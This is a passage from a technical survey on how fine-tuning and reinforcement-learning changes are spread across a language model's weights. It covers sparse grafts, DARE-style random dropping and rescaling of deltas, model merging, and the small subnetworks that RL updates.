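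These percentages are shares of the final accuracy, not of the gain from fine-tuning. The paper includes grafts of randomly chosen weights, which barely change the model at a density of 0.01%, so their scores can stand in for the pre-trained model's. Measured from those scores, the learned graft recovers all of the gain on SST-2 (film reviews), 94% on AG News (news topics), 91% on QNLI and 88% on QQP (duplicate questions).

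The rest of the gain from fine-tuning is harder to locate. On QNLI, enlarging the mask from 0.01% to 1% of the weights raised accuracy only from 84.7 to 86.5, which is 1.5 points below full fine-tuning. With up to 50,000 training examples per class, a graft of 0.03% of the weights scored 88.9, against 91.8 for the fully fine-tuned model, and quadrupling the graft's size added only 0.7 points. A few thousand weights are enough for most of the skill, but the last few points seem to depend on many small changes.

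### Choosing the weights and retraining them

A skill that needs few weights might still be spread so widely that any few would do. The comparisons in the grafting paper rule this out at very low density:

| | Density | SST-2 | AG News | QNLI | QQP | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 92.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 79.6 | 8.6 |
| Learned graft | 0.01% | 92.4 | 91.1 | 84.7 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
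| Graft of highest-Fisher weights | 0.01% | 90.8 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 57.0 | 13.3 |
| Graft of random weights | 0.01% | 77.8 | 65.8 | 50.7 | 51.6 | 20.6 |
| Learned graft's weights, retrained | 0.01% | 92.2 | 91.2 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 2.8 |
| BitFit | 0.1% | 92.4 | 93.0 | 87.8 | 79.4 | 7.2 |

The third row selects weights using the diagonal Fisher, which measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to a small change in each weight. This works well for film reviews but poorly for sentence pairs. The Jaccard overlap between these masks and the learned ones is 8% to 11%. Panigrahi and colleagues describe this as minimal, but it is more than a thousand times the 0.005% expected for two random masks of this density. The two methods therefore select some of the same weights, but the weights they don't share still make a large difference to performance.

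The weights that moved furthest work better as a starting point for learning the mask than as the mask itself. Many of them stayed in the learned mask, but on their own they did much worse than it at low density. The gap narrows at higher densities. *Localize-and-Stitch* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the search in a simpler form, with $m = \sigma(S)$ and a penalty on the sum of the mask's entries. Its learned masks worked best at about 1% density, while masks of the largest deltas needed 5% to 10%.

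The last two rows of the table involve new training. BitFit trains only the biases, the numbers that a layer adds to its output, and leaves all other weights at their pre-trained values. It nearly matches full fine-tuning. But when Panigrahi and colleagues grafted the biases from an ordinary fine-tuned model onto the pre-trained one, the result was poor. Training only the biases can teach a model these tasks, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't put the skill there. So the success of training a small set of weights isn't evidence that full fine-tuning relies on the same set.

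Retraining only the weights in a learned graft, starting from their pre-trained values, gave slightly better accuracy than the graft itself on three of the four tasks. This shows that the chosen weights can learn the task by themselves. Given BitFit's success, though, it is weak evidence that full fine-tuning stored the skill in those weights.

### Calibration and unfamiliar data

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. To measure the error, one sorts the test answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

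$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{conf}(B_k) - \text{acc}(B_k)\,\big|$$

Here $B_k$ is the set of answers in bin $k$ and $N$ is the number of answers. A model with 95% confidence in every answer and 85% accuracy has a calibration error of 10 points. The fine-tuned models were overconfident in much the same way. They had learned their training examples perfectly and were highly confident on most test questions, including the ones they got wrong. Grafting cut the calibration error by roughly two thirds or more with little loss of accuracy.

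The small number of changed weights can't be the whole reason grafting improves calibration. Panigrahi and colleagues compared grafting with LoRA and adapters, two common ways of fine-tuning a model through a small number of added weights. At a density of 0.05%, LoRA had an average calibration error of 7.3 on the four tasks in the table, against 2.7 for a graft of the same size. The comparison isn't fully matched, because they trained LoRA and the adapters with AdamW but took the grafts from models trained with SGD.

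Grafts also did better than the fine-tuned models they came from on data unlike the training data. For a model fine-tuned on MPQA, which contains opinions from news articles, grafting raised the score on film reviews from 77.6 to 84.6 and on Yelp reviews from 74.2 to 83.7. For a model fine-tuned on QNLI, it raised accuracy on MNLI from 65.7 to 71.8 and on SNLI from 62.1 to 80.1. When the new data were closer to the training data, as with film reviews from two sources, grafting made little or no difference.

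Retraining the same weights lost much of this advantage. After retraining on QNLI, accuracy was 67.0 on MNLI and 66.4 on SNLI. BitFit scored lower, at 60.5 and 57.4. Panigrahi and colleagues conclude that grafts capture a core skill without the quirks of the training set.

A simpler explanation for the grafted model's gains on new data is that its weights stay closer to their pre-trained values. An earlier method, WiSE-FT, allows a direct test because it multiplies every delta by the same fraction, which shortens the distance from the pre-trained model without changing the direction. In one transfer between inference tasks, the best WiSE-FT setting scored 80.5 on the original task and 79.6 on the new one, against 84.2 and 80.0 for the best graft. WiSE-FT did better on a pair of sentiment tasks. Much of the benefit on new data may therefore come from undoing part of fine-tuning, regardless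 of which part.

Panigrahi and colleagues also suggest that small grafts help explain why fine-tuning generalizes at all. A model with 100 million adjustable weights can memorize a few thousand examples, and the full model did get 100% of its QNLI training examples right, but only 88% of the test questions. For a graft of about 5,000 weights, the gap between training and test accuracy was about one point. They prove a bound on the gap that grows with the number of weights. Its main term is

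$$2\sqrt{\frac{s \log q + \log \Theta + \log(1/p)}{N}}$$

where $s$ is the number of weights in the graft, $q$ is the number of values each can take, $\Theta$ is the number of different masks that the search could return, $N$ is the number of training examples and $p$ is the chance that the bound fails. The theorem applies to retrained grafts, and extends to ordinary ones if they fit the training data nearly as well. The formula correctly implies that smaller grafts need less data, but it is too loose to explain the measured gap. With 5,000 weights and 8,192 examples it exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, even if each weight could take only two values.

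### Combining grafts

If a graft carries a skill, it should be possible to add several to one model. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on QNLI, then AG News, then SST-2, its accuracy on QNLI fell from 88.0 to 67.5. When they instead trained only the weights in each task's graft, excluding any already used for an earlier task, QNLI accuracy was still 86.5 at the end. The method requires knowing which task a question belongs to, because it assembles a different grafted model for each task.

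He et al. avoided this by combining the grafts into one model. They took twelve RoBERTa models, each fine-tuned on a different task, with an average score of 81.1. Averaging all the weights gave a score of 56.3 across the tasks. Adding a 1% graft from each model to the pre-trained model, and averaging where grafts overlapped, gave 75.9. Full deltas evidently interfere with one another far more than small grafts do, which is a practical reason to look for grafts even if they don't show where a skill is stored.

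### Models trained with AdamW

The single-task RoBERTa grafts described so far come from models trained with SGD. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained with AdamW on film reviews and QNLI, they found no sparse graft that performed well.

The two optimizers distribute changes very differently. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient $g$, while AdamW divides a running average of the gradient, $\bar g$, by the square root of a running average of its square, $v$:

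$$\text{SGD: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g \qquad\qquad \text{AdamW: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \frac{\bar g}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}$$

$\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The AdamW formula leaves out two minor terms. Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 0.001 and another has one of 0.000001. SGD moves the first a thousand times as far as the second. AdamW moves both by about $\eta$ per step, if $\varepsilon$ is small enough to ignore. A delta trained with SGD is therefore concentrated on the weights with large gradients, while one trained with AdamW is spread much more evenly.

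Newer evidence from RL supports this. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with four optimizers. AdamW changed 8.7% of the weights, while SGD changed about 0.01%, with or without a running average of the gradient. RMSProp, which keeps AdamW's division by $\sqrt{v}$ but drops that running average, changed 13.5%, so the division spreads the changes out. These figures are update sparsities, not results from grafts. The trained models were about equally good: SGD averaged 55.8 on six tests and AdamW 55.6, with answers limited to about 3,000 tokens. If training can produce much the same skill with either a concentrated or a widespread delta, then a compact delta reflects the optimizer at least as much as the skill.

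Panigrahi and colleagues first reply that sparse grafts reappear if fine-tuning with AdamW includes a small L1 penalty, which adds 0.001 times the total size of the deltas to the loss. This shows that AdamW can find a compact solution. But the penalty, like diff pruning, explicitly encourages sparsity, so the result doesn't show that AdamW normally finds such a solution.

Their other reply is more persuasive. They trained a single model on eight datasets at once with AdamW and no penalty, and it did contain small grafts. Each graft worked for its own task and for similar ones. They guess that learning several tasks together pushes the skills into separate parts of the model.

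The difference may also come from the search. In the single-task experiments, the search started from the weights that had moved furthest, which is a poor starting point if AdamW moves most weights by similar amounts. For the multi-task model, it started from an empty mask. The search may therefore have missed grafts in some of the single-task AdamW models. This is more plausible because He and colleagues found good 1% grafts in published CLIP image models that other researchers had trained, probably with AdamW. On eight image tasks, the grafts averaged 89.5, against 90.5 for the full models. Since 1% is a hundred times the density in the original RoBERTa experiments, AdamW may spread a skill over many more weights without spreading it over the whole network.

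### Whether the search finds a solution or builds one

A deeper objection is that learning a mask is a form of training. The search uses labelled examples and gradient descent, as fine-tuning does, so it might build a new solution from the available weight changes. It would then find a small set of weights that performs the task even if the fine-tuned model performed it in some other way.

A pre-trained model can learn a task through a mask that zeroes some of its weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Radiya-Dixit and Wang adapted BERT this way, training only the mask and a small output layer for each task. On MRPC, zeroing 1.3% of the weights gave an F1 score of 91.3, against 90.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. Training the output layer alone gave 81.2, the same as answering "yes" every time, so the improvement came from the mask. On MNLI, a harder task, zeroing 12.9% of the weights gave a score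 of 81.5, against 84.3 for ordinary fine-tuning.

Gao, Colombo and Wang (2021), in *Adapting by Pruning*, went further and removed up to half of BERT's weights while staying close to fine-tuning on some tasks. Performance depended on which weights were removed. With half of the weights removed, randomly rearranging the mask within each layer cut the score on a sentence-similarity task from about 0.84 to 0.31. More recent work explicitly treats mask learning as a training method. *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies it after ordinary fine-tuning to choose weights to remove. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses it instead of weight updates to adapt models that handle both images and text.

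The grafting search has more than enough freedom to learn a task in this way. Choosing 8,500 weights out of 85 million takes about 125,000 bits, while the labels of 8,192 two-class training examples contain at most 8,192 bits. The search also processed about as many examples as fine-tuning did. It ran for 100 steps with 1,024 examples each, or about 102,000 in total. Fine-tuning on a two-class task took 16,384 steps with two to eight examples each, or between 33,000 and 131,000 in total.

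There is some evidence that the search did not build a solution itself in the grafting experiments. The same search failed when it had to zero the remaining weights, although good masks of that kind exist for BERT, so it may be too weak to build a solution. This is only partly reassuring, because zeroing a tenth of the weights may damage the model so badly that the search cannot make progress.

A mask's success also depends on the weights it selects from. When Radiya-Dixit and Wang shuffled BERT's weights before learning a mask, the score on MRPC fell to 81.2, the same as always answering "yes". Shuffling the deltas within each matrix and running the same search would help settle the question for grafting, because shuffling keeps the deltas' sizes but destroys any information about the task. If the resulting grafts worked nearly as well as the real ones, the search would be building solutions,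 and if they failed, the skill must have come from fine-tuning. The published comparisons use different masks on the real deltas.

### Larger models

RoBERTa-base is an encoder, which reads a whole text at once, whereas nearly all current language models are decoders, which generate text one token at a time. Panigrahi and colleagues tested one decoder, the smallest GPT-2, and needed five times the density, 0.05%. They again report that grafts recover more than 95% of fine-tuned accuracy, but three of the twelve tasks fall slightly short with 4,096 examples per class. The lowest is MNLI, where the graft scored 67.6 against the fine-tuned model's 72.3, or 93.5% of its accuracy.

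He and colleagues went up to GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, using three published fine-tuned versions and a density of 1%. The grafts scored as follows:

| Test | Full fine-tuning | Graft |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | 27.3 | 26.4 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| ARC (school science) | 47.2 | 47.5 |

He and colleagues attribute the shortfall to their search data, which came from other datasets to avoid training on the test questions. The first row is almost uninformative, since guessing would score 25 on MMLU's four-way questions. The models also had little skill to locate. He and colleagues tried dozens of fine-tuned versions of GPT2-XL and found that most were not noticeably better than the original at the task they were fine-tuned for.

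GPT2-XL dates from 2019, and no one appears to have tested learned sparse grafts on a larger decoder from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work is *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025), which inserts the fine-tuned weights of selected components, such as attention and feed-forward layers, into a language model to trace how the model retrieves facts learned in fine-tuning. It identifies two routes, one at the first name in the sentence and one at the last token before the answer. Because the method grafts components, it does not show whether a few thousand scattered weights would be enough.

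## The view that the changes are redundant

On larger decoders, researchers have mostly tested random masks. In 2024, Yu and colleagues reported that they could revert a random 90% of the weights in most of the fine-tuned models they tried, and 99% in one with 70 billion weights, with little loss in performance. If a random tenth of the changes is enough, the other nine tenths are largely redundant. The tenth that was kept is also largely redundant, because a different random tenth would have worked as well.

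### Drop and rescale

Their method, DARE (for "drop and rescale"), reverts each weight with probability $p$ and multiplies the remaining deltas by $1/(1-p)$:

$$\hat{\delta}_i = \frac{m_i}{1-p}\,\delta_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p \\ 0 & \text{with probability } p \end{cases}$$

At $p = 0.9$ the factor is 10, so a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.50 to 0.52 ends at either 0.50 or 0.70.

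The factor keeps a layer's expected output unchanged. Take one output of a layer with inputs $x_j$, and write $c_j = \delta_j x_j$ for what fine-tuning adds to it through input $j$. Fine-tuning changes this output by $\sum_j c_j$, and after DARE the change is

$$\sum_j \frac{m_j}{1-p}\, c_j$$

The average value of $m_j$ is $1-p$, which cancels the denominator, so the expected change is $\sum_j c_j$ again.

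Yu and colleagues gave this as the reason that DARE works. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, objected that a user draws the mask only once, and a single draw can land far from the average. Since $m_j$ has variance $p(1-p)$, the variance of the output is

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \sum_j c_j^2$$

The first factor is 9 at $p = 0.9$ and 99 at $p = 0.99$. The second grows with the square of the deltas, so doubling every delta quadruples the variance.

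Suppose 1,000 equal deltas each add 0.001 to an output, for a total of 1:

| | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Deltas kept, on average | 100 | 10 |
| Rescaling factor | 10 | 100 |
| Expected change in output | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.095 | 0.315 |
| Expected change without rescaling | 0.1 | 0.01 |

An error of about 10% is probably harmless, while one of about 30% in every output of every layer may not be.

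The example makes DARE look better because all the contributions have the same sign. If 550 of them were positive and 450 negative, the total would be only 0.1, but the standard deviation at $p = 0.9$ would still be 0.095. Real deltas are positive about as often as they are negative. DARE can still work because the noise is added to the pre-trained part of the output, which is usually much larger than the change from fine-tuning.

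### How much can be reverted

Yu and colleagues tested ten decoders with 7 to 70 billion weights, fine-tuned for following instructions, mathematics or programming. They also fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on eight language-understanding tasks. They tried values of $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and 0.99.

Most models still performed well at $p = 0.9$. At 0.99, WizardMath-70B still did well on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, while the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights failed. Yu and colleagues concluded that larger models tolerate a higher $p$, but in their results WizardLM-70B, which follows general instructions, got much worse at 0.9. They suggest that following general instructions needs a broader set of abilities, and therefore changes that depend more on one another.

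Wider layers can explain only part of the trend. If twice as many deltas share the same total effect, the variance halves, so the model can tolerate twice the value of $p/(1-p)$. The main layers of Llama 2, on which these models are based, are 4,096 numbers wide in the 7-billion-weight version and 8,192 in the 70-billion-weight version. This doubling would raise a limit of 0.95 to about 0.97, but not to 0.99.

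Deng and colleagues filled in part of the gap between 0.9 and 0.99 with these GSM8K scores:

| | No reverting | $p = 0.95$ | $p = 0.99$ | $p = 0.99$, tuned factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B, fine-tuned on MetaMath | 42.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| Abel-7B | 58.3 | 37.3 | 0.0 | 20.2 |
| WizardMath-7B | 54.9 | 47.1 | 0.0 | 35.6 |
| MetaMath-7B | 65.5 | 58.2 | 0.0 | 34.9 |

The last column uses a smaller rescaling factor, discussed below. Even at 0.9, the loss is not always negligible. For example, MetaMath-13B fell from 72.3 to 67.1.

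The rescaling is essential. On WizardMath-7B, Yu and colleagues compared each layer's output for each token before and after reverting, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. With rescaling, the similarity stayed above 0.95 at $p = 0.9$. Without it, the similarity was about 0.85 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.68 at $p = 0.9$.

Dropping deltas without rescaling also shrinks their expected total effect. At $p = 0.9$, it leaves the model, on average, only a tenth of the way from its pre-trained to its fine-tuned weights. DARE's success therefore means that a random tenth of the deltas, once rescaled, is a large enough sample to estimate the effect of all of them, not that keeping a tenth of the weights at their fine-tuned values is enough.

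Keeping the largest deltas often gives a worse result than keeping a random selection. When Deng and colleagues kept 5% of the deltas in MetaMath-7B, the model scored 58.2 with a random selection and 22.8 with the largest deltas. It scored 23.6 when they ranked the deltas by size times input strength, as Wanda does for whole weights.

Enlarging the largest deltas doesn't help either. When Yu and colleagues kept only the largest 30% of the deltas in a 7-billion-weight mathematics model, the model scored 46.7 on GSM8K. When they also multiplied these deltas by $1/0.3$, the score fell to 0.37. If the deltas follow a bell curve, the largest 30% already make up 58% of the total size, so multiplying them by $1/0.3$ makes the total nearly twice what it was originally.

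### Random reverting as a control

DARE undermines the common inference that a highly sparse mask shows a few weights hold a skill. Even if a search finds a mask that reverts 90% of the weights without loss, a random mask of the same density might have worked too, so the kept weights may not matter more than the others. Showing that a skill is localized requires showing that the chosen mask beats random ones at equal density. The random deltas should be rescaled, since otherwise the control is too weak.

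Deng and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with diff pruning, the method that trains a delta under a penalty on its non-zero entries. Both methods changed 0.5% of the weights in BERT-large:

| | MRPC | STS-B | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.0 | 86.9 | 61.2 | 93.2 |
| Diff pruning, best version | 89.7 | 86.0 | 61.1 | 93.1 |
| Random deltas, standard factor | 89.6 | 0.0 | 53.2 | 90.1 |
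| Random deltas, tuned factor | 89.9 | 84.2 | 60.1 | 92.2 |

In STS-B, the model rates how similar two sentences are, and in CoLA it judges whether a sentence is grammatical. With a tuned factor, random deltas came within two points of diff pruning on every task. Diff pruning's good results at this density are therefore weak evidence that the weights it selects matter more than others.

Random masks also avoid the objection to grafting that searching for a mask is itself a form of training, because a random mask contains no information about the task. Tuning the factor uses some data, but adjusting one number is far too little to teach the model a skill.

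### How both results can hold

DARE and grafting test different things, although they seem to support opposite conclusions. A graft leaves the weights it keeps at their fine-tuned values, whereas DARE moves them to values the fine-tuned model never had. At $p = 0.9$, DARE puts them ten times as far from their pre-trained values as fine-tuning did.

The densities also differ by a factor of a thousand, since DARE usually keeps 10% of the deltas and the RoBERTa grafts of Panigrahi and colleagues kept 0.01%. Random grafts of that size did badly in their experiments, and rescaling would not have helped. An attention output in RoBERTa-base has 768 inputs, so at 0.01% density it keeps an average of 0.08 deltas. Most outputs would get no change, and about one in 13 would get a single delta, which rescaling would multiply by 10,000.

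At densities in between, choosing the weights may still help. With learned masks at 1% density, He and colleagues lost one point on image tasks. Deng and colleagues lost about eight points with random masks on another image model, from 92.0 to 84.1, even with a tuned factor. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

DARE's success is compatible with a small region holding the skill, because randomly sampling the network's weights also samples that region. If 8,500 weights held the whole skill, DARE at $p = 0.9$ would keep the deltas of about 850 of them and multiply those deltas by ten. DARE's success therefore rules out a small set in which every weight is essential, but not a small set with some redundancy.

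How a model was trained may matter as much as the method used to revert its weights. Suppose that ten weights carry the whole effect in the earlier example, each adding 0.1 to the output. At $p = 0.9$, the standard deviation rises from 0.095 to 0.95, nearly as large as the total effect of 1. DARE therefore suits models whose deltas are spread over many weights, while grafting suits those whose deltas are concentrated in a few. The single-task RoBERTa grafts came from models trained with SGD, but developers normally train large language models with AdamW, which spreads the changes out.

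An experiment with a two-layer network supports this explanation. Deng and colleagues trained the network on photographs of objects, then fine-tuned it on house numbers with different penalties on the deltas. An L2 penalty, which discourages large deltas by penalizing their squares, made random reverting work better. An L1 penalty, which pushes many deltas to zero, made random reverting work worse and keeping the largest deltas work better. The changes for the same task can therefore look localized or redundant depending on the penalty used in fine-tuning.

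### Large deltas and very high drop rates

Yu and colleagues found that dropping only 10% of WizardCoder-Python-13B's deltas, measured from Llama 2, cut its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 63.4 to zero. The model's developers had fine-tuned it from Code Llama, which Meta had made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of code-related data. Most of its deltas are within 0.0002 when measured from Code Llama, but they are often above 0.01 when measured from Llama 2.

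The fine-tuned model was the same in both cases. Redundancy in this sense depends on both the trained model and how far it is from the values its weights revert to.

Deng and colleagues saw the same failure in MetaMath-llema-7B, whose deltas are about 24 times as large as those in MetaMath-7B. The variance formula predicts this fairly well. With contributions about 25 times as large, dropping 10% of the deltas should produce as much noise as dropping 98.5% in MetaMath-7B. MetaMath-7B did fairly well with 95% of its deltas dropped and failed completely at 99%. MetaMath-llema-7B's score fell from 64.5 to 51.0 at 10%, and to zero at 30%.

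When deltas are large, choosing which ones to keep by importance works better than choosing at random, so the advantage of random masks is limited to small deltas. After reverting half of the weights in MetaMath-llema, Deng and colleagues got a score of 54.5 with the Wanda ranking, 47.5 with ranking by size, and zero with random reverting.

For very high drop rates, they changed the rescaling factor. Their method, DAREx, multiplies the surviving deltas by $1/q$, with $q$ larger than $1-p$. This makes the expected effect too small but also reduces the noise. For a single output, the expected squared error is

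$$\left(1 - \frac{1-p}{q}\right)^2 \Big(\sum_j c_j\Big)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{q^2} \sum_j c_j^2$$

and it is smallest at

$$q = (1-p) + p\,\frac{\sum_j c_j^2}{\big(\sum_j c_j\big)^2}$$

With 1,000 equal deltas and $p = 0.99$, the best factor is 91 instead of 100. With 550 positive and 450 negative deltas of the same size, the best factor is only 9, because the noise is much larger than the effect.

Deng and colleagues tried a range of factors and kept the one that scored best on labelled examples. A version without labels chose the factor that changed the last layer's outputs least. On BERT at $p = 0.99$, the best factors were about 56 for CoLA and 30 for SST-2. The best factor raised the SST-2 score from 51.0 with the standard factor to 85.6, compared with 90.3 without reverting. Using a separate factor for each layer raised it to 89.6. The mathematics models in the table above recovered only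 about a third to two thirds of their original scores.

The other remedy is to keep the deltas small during fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with an L2 penalty on the deltas, and it scored 88.2 on SST-2 after they reverted 99% of its weights with the standard factor. BERT-large, with 99.9% of its weights reverted, still scored slightly higher than diff pruning at the same density on both tasks they tested. But the penalty changes the model, so we can't infer from these results how redundant the changes from ordinary fine-tuning are.

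The changes are also less redundant when fine-tuning trains few weights. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with LoRA, dropping 90% of the added weights with the standard factor cut the score on SST-2 from 94.3 to 48.1, about what guessing would give.

### Which changes a model tolerates

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, explained DARE through its effect on the loss instead of on each layer. Suppose an edit changes fine-tuned weight $i$ by $e_i$, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss for that weight, averaged along the path from the fine-tuned to the edited model. The loss then changes by

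$$\Delta L = \sum_i g_i e_i$$

DARE sets $e_i = -\delta_i$ for a reverted weight and $e_i = \frac{p}{1-p}\delta_i$ for a kept one. If the mask is independent of the product $\delta_i g_i$, the expected contribution of each weight is

$$-p\,\delta_i g_i + (1-p)\,\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta_i g_i = 0$$

With billions of weights, the sum should be close to its expected value. The mask doesn't have to be random, as long as it is unrelated to the product of delta and gradient.

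Tang and colleagues tested this condition on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. They multiplied some of the deltas by a number $k$ and the rest by $(1-kp)/(1-p)$, which keeps the average unchanged. DARE is the case $k = 0$. They selected the first group in three ways, using six values of $k$ from 0.5 to 1.5. When they selected deltas at random, the GSM8K score stayed between 75.4 and 76.4. When they selected all negative deltas, it stayed between 74.2 and 76.0. When they selected all weights with a negative product of delta and gradient, it fell to 26.8 at $k = 0.9$ and to almost zero at every other value.

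If about half of the products are negative, $k = 0.9$ changes every delta by only 10%. A model that can lose most of its deltas at random can therefore fail when each delta changes slightly in a coordinated way, so the deltas are redundant under random damage but not under every kind of damage.

One of these results doesn't fit the explanation. At $k = 1.1$, the edit enlarges the deltas with negative products and shrinks those with positive ones. Based on the gradient at the fine-tuned model, this should lower the loss, but the score fell to 0.15. The edit is in effect a gradient descent step that moves every weight by a tenth of its delta, and the step was probably so large that the gradient changed along the way.

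The independence assumption has the same weakness. It implies that DARE leaves the loss unchanged at any $p$, which is false at 0.99. The gradients along the path depend on which weights the mask reverts, and allowing for this to second order adds an expected change of

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p} \sum_i H_{ii}\,\delta_i^2$$

where $H_{ii}$ measures how sharply the loss curves as weight $i$ changes. The term grows with $p/(1-p)$ and with the squared deltas, just like the noise in a layer's output. The two accounts therefore agree on when DARE should fail.

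Tang and colleagues also found that LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct could still perform well with a negative $k$, which reverses the sign of some of the deltas. The result is less surprising given how much noise this adds. With $k = -1$, the variance is four times that of dropping the same weights, so reversing a random 10% of the deltas produces about as much noise as dropping 31%.

These results don't justify their conclusion that it is probably futile to infer a model's behaviour from changes in a few weights. The independence condition excludes selecting weights by the product of delta and gradient, which is how the search for a graft selects them. Random edits can leave a model's behaviour intact even if a small, well-chosen set of changes can reproduce it.

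### Models trained with reinforcement learning

The evidence so far comes mostly from models trained with SFT. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct is a partial exception because Meta trained it with both SFT and RL, so its deltas mix the effects of the two. No one appears to have published a direct test, which would apply DARE to a single model before and after RL. Two studies from 2026 instead use DARE as a step in merging, which combines the deltas of several models into one model.

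Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, averaged the deltas of pairs of RL models with 7 billion weights. On GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of problems, each merged model scored 3 to 18 points below the average of its two parents. A pair of SFT models improved when merged. Dropping 90% of the deltas first made little difference to the RL pairs:

| RL pair | GSM8K, plain average | GSM8K, with DARE | MATH, plain average | MATH, with DARE |
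|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second model | 82.4 | 83.2 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| First and third model | 83.0 | 83.5 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Second and third model | 78.4 | 80.4 | 60.8 | 60.8 |

The averaging did the damage, not the random reverting. The test was severe in one respect, because RL had changed only 14.3% of the first model's weights, and DARE left only about 1.4% of all its weights different from their starting values. But the model RL started from scored 86.0 and 71.5, higher than any of the merged models, so the merged models may have had no gain from RL for DARE to remove.

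In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged three RL models, trained for programming, using software tools and remembering long texts. The starting model averaged 48.7 on 12 tests. Adding up scaled deltas gave an average of 58.3, and applying DARE first raised it to 63.3. On one of the tool-use tests, the starting model scored 55.0, the model trained for tool use 89.0, the merge without DARE 69.5 and the merge with DARE 89.5.

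So at least one skill learned through RL survived random reverting. The result probably improved on the plain merge because the three deltas conflicted less. The tool-use model may also be unusual, since RL changed 46.2% of its weights, compared with 3.2% of the programming model's. Wu and colleagues argue that updates this dense resemble those from SFT, and their own merging method generally uses lower drop rates for sparser RL models.

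## The view that reinforcement learning leaves most weights alone

Most RL models have far fewer weights to revert than the SFT models on which DARE was first tried, because most of their weights did not visibly change during training. Mukherjee and colleagues found this in 2025 by comparing published models from before and after training. They concluded that RL works through a small subnetwork that emerges during training without anyone selecting it.

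### Published models before and after RL

Their main comparison covers ten RL models and seven training methods. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged after RL, at a tolerance of 0.00001. The SFT stages they examined left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Some of the RL models are:

| Model | Method | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GRPO | 68.5% |
| Mistral-ORPO-beta (7B) | ORPO | 76.9% |
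| Eurus-2-7B | PRIME | 77.0% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | PPO | 80.8% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% |
| Eurus-7B | KTO | 96.0% |

GRPO, PPO and PRIME are on-policy methods, in which the model generates new answers throughout training and learns from their scores. KTO and ORPO, like DPO, train the model on a fixed set of answers that people or other models have judged.

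The most surprising entry is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL directly from the pre-trained model, without SFT, for more than 8,000 steps. Tulu 3 8B gives the most direct comparison between the two kinds of training because its developers applied them one after the other. SFT left 6.8% of the weights unchanged, and DPO left 81.4% unchanged.

The same paper includes exceptions to this range. Its appendix lists a second ORPO model, Mistral-ORPO-alpha, with 53.2% of its weights unchanged, and one of the paper's own DPO runs left 63.3% unchanged. RL usually leaves most weights at their old values, but Yu, Ma and colleagues later found that only 34.7% were unchanged in JustRL, a mathematics model trained with verifiable rewards from the same distilled DeepSeek model as DeepScaleR.

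### Retraining only the changed weights

If RL works through a small subnetwork, training that subnetwork alone should give the same result. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this in two stages. They first trained the whole model and recorded which weights had changed. That gave them a mask $m$, with a one for every changed weight. They then went back to the starting model and trained it again on the same data, with the same settings and the same number of steps, but multiplied the gradient by the mask before every update:

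$$g_{\text{masked}} = m \odot \nabla L(\theta)$$

Every weight outside the mask therefore received a gradient of zero and kept its starting value.

They did this with two very different methods. One was DPO on Tulu 3 8B, with a single pass through a set of preference pairs. The other was PRIME, which scores the steps of an answer as well as its result, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 15 passes through two sets of mathematics problems. With DPO, 94.0% of the retrained model's weights were within 0.00001 of their values in the fully trained model, compared with 90.5% for PRIME.

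Test scores stayed the same or rose when only the subnetwork was trained. The average on five reasoning tests went from 40.3 with full DPO to 41.9 with the subnetwork alone. With PRIME, the score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, went from 69.8 to 72.2, a gain of 12 problems that could be luck. In the DPO experiment, the training loss was also consistently lower with the subnetwork alone.

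Mukherjee and colleagues present this as a stronger claim than the lottery ticket hypothesis. A lottery ticket only has to match the full network's accuracy, while the retrained subnetwork also comes close to the full network's weight values. The subnetwork also emerges from ordinary training, without pruning.

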